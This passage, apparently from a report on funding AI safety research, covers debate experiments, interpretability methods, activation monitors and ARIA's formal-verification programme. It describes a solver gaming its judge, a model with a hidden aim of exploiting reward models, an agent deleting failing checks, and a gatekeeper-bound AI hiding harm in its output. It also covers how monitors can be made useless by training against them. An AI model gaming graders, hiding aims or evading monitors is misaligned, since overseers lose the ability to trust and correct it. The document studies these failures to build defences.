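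Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

The experiment worked only because the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Human experts have similar weaknesses, and training would push a model to exploit them just as persistently. The best reason to run such experiments on people may be to find these weaknesses before a model exploits them.

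### When experts share a mistake

A large panel of experts corrects individual mistakes only if its members make different ones. If each expert is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 101 experts is right about 98% of the time. But if 80% of experts find a flawed argument convincing, the majority will almost certainly be wrong. A reward model trained on their comparisons will score the flawed argument 1.39 higher (the log-odds of 80%), and more labels will make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

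Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared mistakes on alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, and they doubt that debate or similar methods can fully prevent them. Breaking a hard question into smaller ones helps only if people can judge the smaller ones correctly, and current methods cannot combine correlated evidence well.

Common ways of cleaning data can hide disagreement between annotators. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA kept the three most similar judgements of each comparison and dropped the comparison if even those differed widely. This makes sense for training a reward model, but the high agreement in the published data is partly a result of the filtering, which removed the judgements that someone studying oversight would most want.

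### Old labels and small datasets

A preference label compares two particular answers, and better models soon stop making the mistakes those answers contain. The answers in HelpSteer3 came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. Wang and colleagues describe the open datasets of 2022 and 2023 as low in quality, partly because weak models wrote the answers. Elasky and colleagues write that labels usually arrive after training has already changed the model they were meant to correct.

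The PRISM ratings stayed useful longer than this suggests. People rated answers from 21 models of the time in 2023, and their ratings still improved a newer model. General tastes probably change slowly, but the errors an expert has to catch change with every generation of models.

The amount of data isn't always the limit either. Chen and colleagues came close to a released Claude model's alignment scores on ten known failures with only about 2,400 training examples. These came from simple templates and public datasets, so they needed no new expert labels. The result is little evidence about failures that nobody can yet measure, but it weakens the case for buying millions of general preferences.

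### Feedback that would keep its value

The expert feedback that stays useful longest is probably an answer key for testing oversight. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources. One is tasks that specialists can judge reliably and other people can't, such as spotting a dangerous drug combination in a long treatment plan. Researchers can give these tasks to non-specialists who have AI help and measure how close they come to the specialists' verdict. The other is completed research whose outcome a model could not have seen in training. The actual result is the answer, so the test doesn't depend on experts being right.

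Records of supervision would also remain useful if they included disagreements, changes of mind and the time each judge took. Such records would show how people make mistakes, which changes more slowly than models do. Rubrics stay useful longer than preference labels, at least until every model passes, because each rubric is written for a question and specialists can apply it to any later model's answer.

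A standing panel would be better than a fixed library for judging new models' work. A thousand specialists working five hours a week for 50 weeks would provide 250,000 hours a year and cost about $33 million. The answer key would take 30,000 hours if three specialists each spent two hours on each of its 5,000 tasks. A hundred experiments, each using 500 judges for an hour, would take another 50,000. The panel would spend the remaining 170,000 hours judging the latest models while the judgements could still influence their training. Five years of this would cost about $163 million, excluding staff and software.

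A panel could recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers in these numbers, but not experienced alignment researchers, who are best qualified to judge whether alignment research is sound. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 of them at $150 an hour. A panel could offer several times that rate, but the hours they worked for it would be taken from their own research.

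## Interpretability at scale

An expert who compares two reports can judge only what the agent wrote. Interpretability researchers study what a model computes before it writes anything, which may reveal problems that its report and written reasoning both leave out. The field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), has authors from at least a dozen companies, universities and nonprofits.

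These researchers have three aims. Some want a full account of a model's mechanisms, detailed enough to explain anything the model does. Others want tools for answering a particular safety question, such as why the shop owner's agent deletes failing checks. Others build monitors, which read a model's internal activity while people use it and raise an alarm if, for example, the agent starts to hide something. A full account might need an enormous catalogue that thousands of machines could fill in. Tools for particular questions mostly need experienced researchers, and the cost of monitors grows with how much the model is used.

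### Why one neuron may seem to do several jobs

A language model passes each word fragment through a stack of layers, often between 50 and 100. The layers share a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads the list and adds its output to those numbers. The numbers the model computes along the way, called activations, change with every fragment, while its weights stay fixed after training.

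Much of a layer's work happens in a block of neurons called an MLP. Each neuron calculates one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed pattern by that number, and adds the result to the stream. Early studies found many neurons that responded to unrelated things. In one image model, for example, researchers found a neuron that became active for the faces of cats but also for car fronts. Researchers therefore can't reliably tell which concepts a model is using just by listing its active neurons.

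The usual explanation is superposition. On this view, a model has far more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction (a pattern across many neurons), and the directions overlap slightly. Each neuron is therefore part of many patterns.

A list of d numbers can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more if they can overlap a little. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.01 for a list of 10,000 numbers. If k concepts are active at full strength, their overlaps add a random error of about √(k/d) to the reading of any other concept. For that same list, 100 active concepts produce an error of 0.1, small enough for a model to work despite it, while 10,000 produce an error of 1, as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once, which is plausible because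 most text is unrelated to most concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It rewrites an activation x as a combination of a few active features, chosen from a list of thousands or millions, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

Here f lists the strength of every feature, x̂ is the rebuilt activation, E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

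loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σfᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose a model stores three concepts in two numbers: "failing check" as (1, 0), "deadline" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "payment" as (−0.5, −0.87). When only "deadline" is active, at strength 2, the activation is (−1, 1.74). Measuring it along the three directions gives about −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activation almost perfectly from the remaining "deadline" value of 2.

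When "deadline" and "payment" are both active at strength 1, the activation is (−1, 0). The measurements are now −1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the rebuilt activation is (−0.5, 0), half the size of the original. Different weights would fix this case, but no choice of weights rebuilds every combination correctly.

Anthropic applied the method to one of its commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet, in 2024. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features for a single layer. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers turned it up, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

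### Explaining millions of features by machine

Nobody can read 34 million features, so researchers use other models to explain them. OpenAI published an early version of this method in 2023, which explained neurons rather than features.

1. Researchers run the model over a large body of text and save the passages where a feature is most active.
2. A second model reads the passages and writes a short description, such as "customers mentioning deadlines".
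3. Another model sees only the description and predicts how active the feature will be in new passages.
4. A program scores the description by comparing the predictions with the real activity.

Suppose that a language model reads 10,000 tokens, at $1 per million, and writes 500 tokens, at $5 per million, to explain and score one feature. That costs 1.25 cents. An AI agent that designs its own experiments on each feature might process 500,000 tokens at an average of $2 per million, which would cost $1 per feature.

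The same prices apply to neurons. A neuron in a modern model can add its pattern to the residual stream or subtract it, and researchers describe these two "poles" separately because they may have different functions. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 3.3 million poles. With 20,000 weights per neuron, a model with a trillion weights would have 50 million neurons and 100 million poles.

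| What the machines explain | Number | Short description | Agent's investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features at one layer | 34 million | $425,000 | $34 million |
| Autoencoder features at 100 layers | 3.4 billion | $42.5 million | $3.4 billion |
| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | 3.3 million | $41,000 | $3.3 million |
| Neuron poles in a model with a trillion weights | 100 million | $1.25 million | $100 million |

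Explaining features in this way can use a megaproject's budget, and the work can be split into fully independent tasks. Whether it produces results depends on how much of the model the features capture.

### What autoencoders leave out

Researchers can measure what an autoencoder misses by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how features interact across layers requires inserting several autoencoders, which may make the predictions even worse.

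Published results hid this because they usually reported the rise in prediction error on an ordinary scale, where it looks small. A typical scaling curve, with numbers close to those DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, is

prediction error = 1.7 + k·C^(−0.15)

where C is the computing power used in training and k is a constant. For a model with an error of 2.0, a rise to 2.12 is equivalent to losing 90% of the computing power, and a rise to 2.3 is equivalent to losing 99%. The last improvements in a model are the most expensive, and probably include much of the sophisticated behaviour that safety researchers care about.

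Leo Gao, who has also worked on autoencoders, largely agreed with Bushnaq but added that a good autoencoder should also have features people can explain. Nanda replied that the right scaling curve is hard to find for most models, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite poor reconstruction.

Nanda's team then spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and was mostly disappointed. The team had predicted that classifiers built from a few features would handle unfamiliar data better, but they generally did not. Attempts to remove knowledge from a model through its features also went poorly. The team concluded that it had lost time improving reconstruction scores when nobody knew what score would be good enough. Autoencoders were still useful for exploring a model when researchers didn't know what they were looking for.

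### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that replaces the list of features with ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pair of models that translate an activation into words and back.

1. Researchers make copies of the model they want to study and leave the original unchanged.
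2. They run text through the original and record its activations at one layer.
3. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its instructions and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
4. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation.
5. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error, and makes the verbaliser more likely to write the kinds of explanation that led to small errors.

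If h is the activation and z is the explanation, both models train to reduce the average of

‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Nobody has to label anything, because the original activation is the correct answer. But the formula does not require the text to be true or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They therefore first trained both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model, and this was enough to explain 30–40% of the variation in activations. Further training raised this to 60–80%.

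The two copies could in principle have developed a private code. To check, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. Accuracy fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Results on audits

The method helped Anthropic explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian before the model began its answer, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the question. This suggested that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and researchers then found such examples.

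In another case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate method, which traces how features affect an answer, supported this.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more systematic test, in which an auditing agent investigated the model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. That model has a hidden aim of exploiting reward models. The agent found this aim in 12–15% of attempts when it had the new tool but no access to the training data. Without the tool, it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with a sparse autoencoder.

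This is progress, but developers can't clear a model for release with a tool that fails in at least 85% of attempts. The result also depended on the layer, since explanations from a later layer included some of the model's odd habits but not the aim behind them. When the agent could search the documents from which the model had learned about reward models, searching worked well and the new tool added nothing.

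The explanations also contain many false statements. Given a passage about Korean history, the verbaliser might name a historical source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring fragments were more likely to be true. They could check only claims about the text, because there are no known correct answers against which to check claims about a model's reasoning, which matter most in an audit.

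Training is cheap for a small model. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, the main stage took 1.5 days on 16 chips, or about $1,700 at $3 per chip-hour. Reading the activations is expensive because each one needs an explanation of about 500 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, explaining the activation at every token would cost $75 for a 10,000-token transcript and $7,500 for a million-token transcript.

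### Google DeepMind and Anthropic narrow their aims

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now picks problems that matter for AGI safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, which have a clear score that should improve only if the research is working. Nanda had already told Wiblin that the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead.

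One of the team's main examples, which Nanda also used in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests by subtracting a single direction from its activations, which raised its rate of misaligned behaviour in some tests from zero to about 8%. They did this without anything like a full account of the model.

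*the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this approach judges understanding by the wrong standard. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and the results then have to beat simpler methods that only read its output. Projects therefore survive if they improve a score, whether or not anyone has understood anything. The paper also considers natural language autoencoders a failure for both understanding and monitoring, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and the verbaliser can invent the reasoning that a monitor is supposed to detect.

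Another critic pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. This is a fair warning against closing down open-ended research, but it doesn't help a funder decide how much to spend on it. DeepMind's team did not rule out that the ambitious goal could succeed with more time and investment, but argued that, at the margin, more researchers should work on narrower problems.

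Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly pursued a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully, but now favours work likely to help safety within 18 months. Explaining networks completely has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable.

Lindsey also gives reasons for Anthropic's decision that are unrelated to the difficulty of a full account. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Models have also attacked real systems, which has created urgent work for people who can investigate why. Anthropic's decision is therefore only partial evidence that full understanding is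 out of reach, since a team could believe it possible in ten years and still put it aside to work on problems that arrive sooner.

### Goodfire's case for reading neurons directly

Goodfire, an interpretability company, thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. Its researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in early models. Cammarata had helped find the best-known example of superposition, a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 that seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. He now says that nothing later in the network reads the car feature back out, and that he knows of no other published example.

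Cammarata's main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a version with newer design features and the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger version had several for different kinds. If superposition were the usual response to a shortage of neurons, the small versions would be expected to pack unrelated concepts into single neurons.

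Cammarata attributes most of the apparent confusion in language models to neurons that branch out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, including Kimi K3. These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as he admits, and on how far researchers look into a neuron's weaker activity.

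*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more precisely on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised prediction error by 2.9%. On the scaling curve above, for a model with an error of 2.0, this is equivalent to losing about 70% of the computing power. Goodfire calls the effect modest, but that is a large loss, though it compares well with the losses from putting a sparse autoencoder at just one layer.

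Goodfire's agents also experimented on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a vague description is enough to distinguish car reviews, for example, from random text. The descriptions also did well on two harder tests. When a neuron was switched off, simulating its strong activity from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A model could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion fragments of ordinary text.

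### Replies to Goodfire

Work outside the company supports part of the claim. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a small Llama model adds the name "John" in contexts that look unrelated, such as the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

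Researchers have found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent related concepts, so the fact can still be read from the model, but not by looking up a single entry in a catalogue.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both sides may be partly right. The residual stream has to carry information from every layer, so it needs compression much more than the neurons do. Superposition in both places would also cause too much interference. If this is correct, a catalogue of neurons could be accurate while the information passed between them remained hard to interpret.

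The most important objection for safety concerns the text in Goodfire's tests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that researchers want interpretability to predict behaviour in situations nobody has tried, so descriptions that work on ordinary text are not enough. The post proposes tests on nonsense, malicious prompts, unusual system instructions and patterns the model must learn on the spot. It also proposes that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Goodfire's three tests involve predicting the activity of neurons, which is easier.

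OpenAI evidently takes the work seriously. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. A public programme should therefore not assume that it alone would pay to test these claims.

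### What each aim could do with a large budget

Research on tools for particular questions can use tens of millions of dollars well, and perhaps a few hundred million. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers were doing pragmatic interpretability. At $1 million each, including computing, they would cost $30–60 million a year. The tools are often very cheap. Anthropic's J-lens, for example, reads out the concepts in an activation with one table of numbers per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding noisy data. People who can think of such a method and tell whether its results are real are scarce, and they take years to train.

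Monitors come closest to meeting the conditions for a large budget. The work is easy to divide because each conversation can have its own monitor, and researchers can grade monitors on model organisms. A new model needs new monitors, but researchers can reuse the software and test cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw their method transfer well between versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully.

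The simplest monitor is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For 10,000 numbers this takes about 20,000 calculations, while a large model does 100 billion or more to process a single token. A company can therefore run probes on everything the model processes, but even an accurate probe raises many false alarms when misbehaviour is rare.

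Suppose a company runs ten million agent sessions a day, and one in 100,000 involves serious misbehaviour. A probe that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise about 10,090 alarms a day, of which 90 would be real. A natural language autoencoder could then explain 1,000 activations from each flagged session for $7.50 per session, or about $28 million a year. If these explanations ruled out 99% of the false alarms and kept most of the real ones, people would need to read fewer than 200 sessions a day.

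No published result shows that the method is accurate enough for this. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Developers would also have to avoid training models against the alarms, because that training could make the monitors useless. The companies whose products need monitoring should pay most of the running costs. Public money would do more good if spent on difficult test cases and on outside researchers who attack the monitors. Together, these would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars at most.

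A full account meets some of the conditions only if Goodfire is right. Agents could then describe neurons in parallel, and a program could grade the descriptions. But describing each neuron doesn't necessarily explain a model's behaviour, which can depend on combinations of neurons. A model with 50 million neurons has about 1.25 × 10¹⁵ pairs, and examining them all at one cent each would cost $12.5 trillion. The neurons in most pairs hardly affect each other, but nobody knows how many important combinations remain. Developers also replace frontier models within months, and a catalogue of one model may be of little use for the next.

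A sensible first step would be to catalogue the neurons of one open model the size of Qwen3-32B. The agents' investigations would cost about $3.3 million at the assumed price. Independent researchers could then use the catalogue to predict how the model responds to malicious and unfamiliar prompts, and compare their accuracy with that of people who had only read the prompts. If the catalogue gave them a clear advantage, it would be worth spending $100 million to run the same test on a model with a trillion weights. If it didn't, there would be little point in describing more neurons.

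## Mathematical guarantees and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Evaluations, audits and neuron catalogues can at best show how a model will probably behave. Some researchers want proof instead, so they work on formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Engineers already use such proofs for some systems in aircraft and railways. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into using AI to extend them to much more complicated systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page.

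### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the framework behind the programme and defines a guarantee as having three parts.

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, either with a proof or with a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

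Without a world model, a proof can cover only a system's inputs and outputs. It might show that a small change to a photograph never changes the label a network gives it, but not that a car using the network won't hit anyone.

Each part can be weak or strong. A weak world model could be a trained network that nobody can interpret, and a strong one could be a set of causal models that experts have checked line by line. Dalrymple and colleagues count ordinary testing and red-teaming as weak forms of verification, because testers don't know how much of a system's possible behaviour they have missed.

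### A guarantee for a water tank

Suppose a controller manages a water tank, whose level must never fall below 1 metre or rise above 9. Every hour it measures the level x and pumps water in or out. The level an hour later is

x′ = x + u(x) + w

Here u(x) is the change the controller makes, and w is the combined effect of rain and customers. The controller moves the level halfway back to 5 metres, so u(x) = (5 − x)/2. Under the world model's assumptions, w stays between −1 and 1, and the level starts between 4 and 6 metres.

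A barrier certificate is a function that separates every state the system can reach from the unsafe ones. One that works here is

B(x) = (x − 5)² − 9

which is zero or negative when the level is between 2 and 8 metres. The verifier checks three facts about it.

1. B is never positive at a starting level. Between 4 and 6 metres, it is at most −8.
2. B is positive at every unsafe level. Below 1 metre or above 9, it is more than 7.
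3. If B is not positive now, it won't be positive in an hour. A level within 3 metres of the target moves to within 1.5 metres of it, and w adds at most 1, so the new level is within 2.5.

The tank therefore stays safe forever in this model, through every possible sequence of rain and demand. If a neural network controlled the pump, the verifier would have to prove the third fact for the network's action at every level from 2 to 8 metres. An AI could find B by trial and error, because the check doesn't depend on how anyone found it.

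The proof assumes that the gauge and pump work, that the specification gives the right limits and that w never exceeds 1 metre. If a storm adds 4 metres in an hour when the level is 6 metres, the tank reaches 9.5 metres even though the proof is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including such errors in the guarantee. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability of at least

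(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 100,000 per hour, this is about 92% for a year. If ε is one in 1,000, it is close to zero for a year but 97.6% for a day. Operators can therefore get a stronger guarantee by running a system for a short period and verifying it again before the next period.

### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to use this framework to put a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world. His *Safeguarded AI* (2024) describes a workflow that would go roughly like this for a power grid.

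1. AI models help engineers write a world model of the grid and a specification, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. People audit both.
2. A powerful AI trains a controller for this one task.
3. AI models search for a certificate that the controller meets the specification.
4. A small checking program, which is itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate. If it finds a failure, training continues with that case as an example.
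5. An accepted controller runs the grid while a monitor compares measurements with the world model. If they disagree, a simpler backup controller takes over.

The backup controller also reduces what the verifier has to prove. In one design, the verifier shows only that, over the next two steps or so, the backup could still bring the grid to a safe state. It doesn't have to show that the main controller is always safe.

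The powerful AI has no direct access to the grid, but it could still hide something harmful in the controller it supplies. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, addresses this worry in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. If the verifier also proves that only one solution meets the specification, the AI can only supply that solution or refuse, which gives it one bit of influence. With k acceptable solutions, it would have at most log₂(k + 1) bits, or about 10 bits if there were 1,000. The argument works well for a problem with a single right answer, but it gives little protection for a neural network, which usually has an astronomical number of acceptable settings.

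### How ARIA changed its programme

ARIA began the programme in 2024 with three technical areas.

| Original area | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | A common language and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Continues as "Tooling", with more money |
| Machine learning | One organisation to adapt frontier models to the gatekeeper workflow | Cancelled in November 2025 |
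| Applications | Trials in areas such as power grids, supply chains and clinical trials | Now focused on cybersecurity |

The original aim was political as well as technical. Dalrymple hoped to convince governments and companies that systems with mathematical guarantees could protect humanity from rogue AI within 15 years, while producing more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. Rivals might then find it rational to agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers.

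The machine-learning area was to receive the largest single award. The call for bids, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million to one British nonprofit with excellent security and an independent board. Companies and universities could host the work only by setting up a separate nonprofit. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA paid several teams to prepare proposals, which were due on October 1.

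ARIA then stopped the competition. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than expected. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable because many of the abilities it would have developed were likely to arrive "by default". Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, the agency's leaders agreed.

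ARIA later dropped a planned second round of trials in areas such as power grids. It had started from the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which it now considers false. A gatekeeper is much less useful if anyone can use a similar model without one. Ammann took over from Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser.

Ammann's new thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, from May 2026, changed the programme's aim because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software, hardware designs and control systems. The £18 million went to tooling, including a shared database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof and lets many agents work on their own copies before merging the results. Other teams are designing ways for people to write and audit specifications,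 and for the public to have a say in which risks are acceptable.

The programme is starting with cybersecurity. On May 20, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) invited bids for £20 million of work by three to six "blue teams", which build and verify software, and one "red team", which attacks it. They work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building, one of attacks and one of review. Each blue team receives £2.5–3.5 million and typically has two to four people. ARIA expects a team to spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle. Over five to eight cycles, that could total £1–1.6 million, nearly half the grant. The call was still open in the autumn, when Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed October 31 as the next deadline.

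Ammann describes the tooling area as "fully funded", while some money for applications remained unallocated. This means that ARIA has committed its tooling budget, but researchers might still have use for more. The whole programme costs only about £17 million a year until it ends in 2027, far below the lower threshold for a megaproject. A funder with hundreds of millions would need a plan for much more work than ARIA has tried to fund.

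### What a proof used to cost

The standard example of verified software is seL4. It is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what other programs can do. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C with a proof of 200,000 lines, or 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Design, programming and verification took about 25 person-years, though much of that went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

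The first proof showed that the C code does what its specification requires. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues extended the proof to the binary code that runs on the chip and proved that the kernel enforces its access rules. Another project, the CompCert compiler, needed about 100,000 lines of proof and six person-years, according to ARIA.

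At $200,000 per person-year, seL4 would have cost $5 million, or about $670 per verified line. That is less than the estimate of $1,000 a line that *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) cites for a conventionally developed high-assurance kernel. But at seL4's price, a system of 30 million lines would cost $20 billion, and probably more, because proof effort has tended to grow faster than code size.

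Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led DARPA's HACMS programme, which tested whether verified software could withstand real attackers. HACMS put verified components, including seL4, into working vehicles, and the components held up against sustained attack, even on a helicopter that carries people. This is strong evidence that proofs about software can be useful outside the laboratory.

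*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) attributes the progress partly to faster processors, better automation, and the decision to develop code and proof together instead of verifying finished software. The last factor is discouraging for anyone hoping to verify an existing frontier model, since its developers didn't train it with a proof in mind.

### Proofs written by AI

AI has made many proofs much easier to produce. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications for which language models had to write both a program and a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates many proof steps, compared with 44% in a verified form of Rust and 27% in Lean.

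Proofs about real systems were harder. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) describes two reasoning models trying to prove a typical seL4 theorem. Both identified the theorem as coming from seL4 but misused wp, a specialised proof command. The researchers gave them the error messages several times, but their new attempts still failed.

Other projects were already doing better. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (February 2026) describes an AI that wrote one large, coherent proof with guidance from a user, whereas earlier tools had mostly proved small, separate statements. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026) reports that an agent built on Claude Code proved every theorem in an expert-written library for separation logic, a method for reasoning about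 how programs use memory. The agent did the same for a verification project built on that library.

Simple automatic checks helped the agent most. They stop proof steps that run forever, reject proofs that leave out a required statement, and pass the rest to the proof checker. They also reject any proof that ends with "Admitted", a command that makes the checker accept a theorem without proof.

These experiments and AI's recent proofs of open mathematical problems show that the labour that made seL4 expensive is becoming cheap. In the separation-logic test, however, experts had already written the definitions and the statements to prove. The experiments also used different theorems and proof languages, so they don't measure how quickly AI is improving.

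### The case for a large budget

Proof search meets the conditions for absorbing money about as well as DNA sequencing did. Thousands of agents can try different lemmas, the intermediate results in a large proof. A small program can check every attempt, so nobody has to trust the agents. A proven lemma stays proven, and other people can build on it. Updating the software may require new proofs, but agents can search for those too.

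Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than ordinary tests because a proof has to cover every case. Suppose the specification for the shop's checkout page requires that customers always pay the exact total of their basket. If an agent can't repair the page and has no permission to change the specification, it can't get a valid proof by deleting a check.

Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the cost of verifying each system to fall. Evaluators have to repeat their tests for every new model, whereas a good specification and proof method might serve many systems. Companies would then have less reason to skip verification.

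All of this applies mainly to finding proofs. If people spend a fifth of a project's time writing and auditing specifications, even instant proofs would make the project at most five times faster, by Amdahl's law.

### Writing the specification

The limits for a water tank are easy to write down. Dalrymple and colleagues give the harder example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the user's life, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. It could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden subjects, may fail once a capable system looks for ways around it.

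Proponents reply that many useful specifications can name states to avoid instead of defining everything people value. It can also help to specify a whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can say formally what it means to recognise a pedestrian in every possible image, but engineers can specify that a car must not hit anything. AI could suggest specifications and find cases where two versions conflict. Ammann adds that other approaches to safety face the same gap between what people want and what they specify, and that outsiders can at least inspect a written specification.

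These replies are convincing for tanks, grids and cryptographic software. They are weaker for general AI systems, and Ammann does not consider the approach promising for safe chatbots. Having AI draft the specification also brings back the problem of supervision, since a specification can be wrong in ways its readers tend to miss. Ammann acknowledges in the thesis that as machines take over the proofs, trust rests more on the specifications and assumptions.

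### When the world model is wrong

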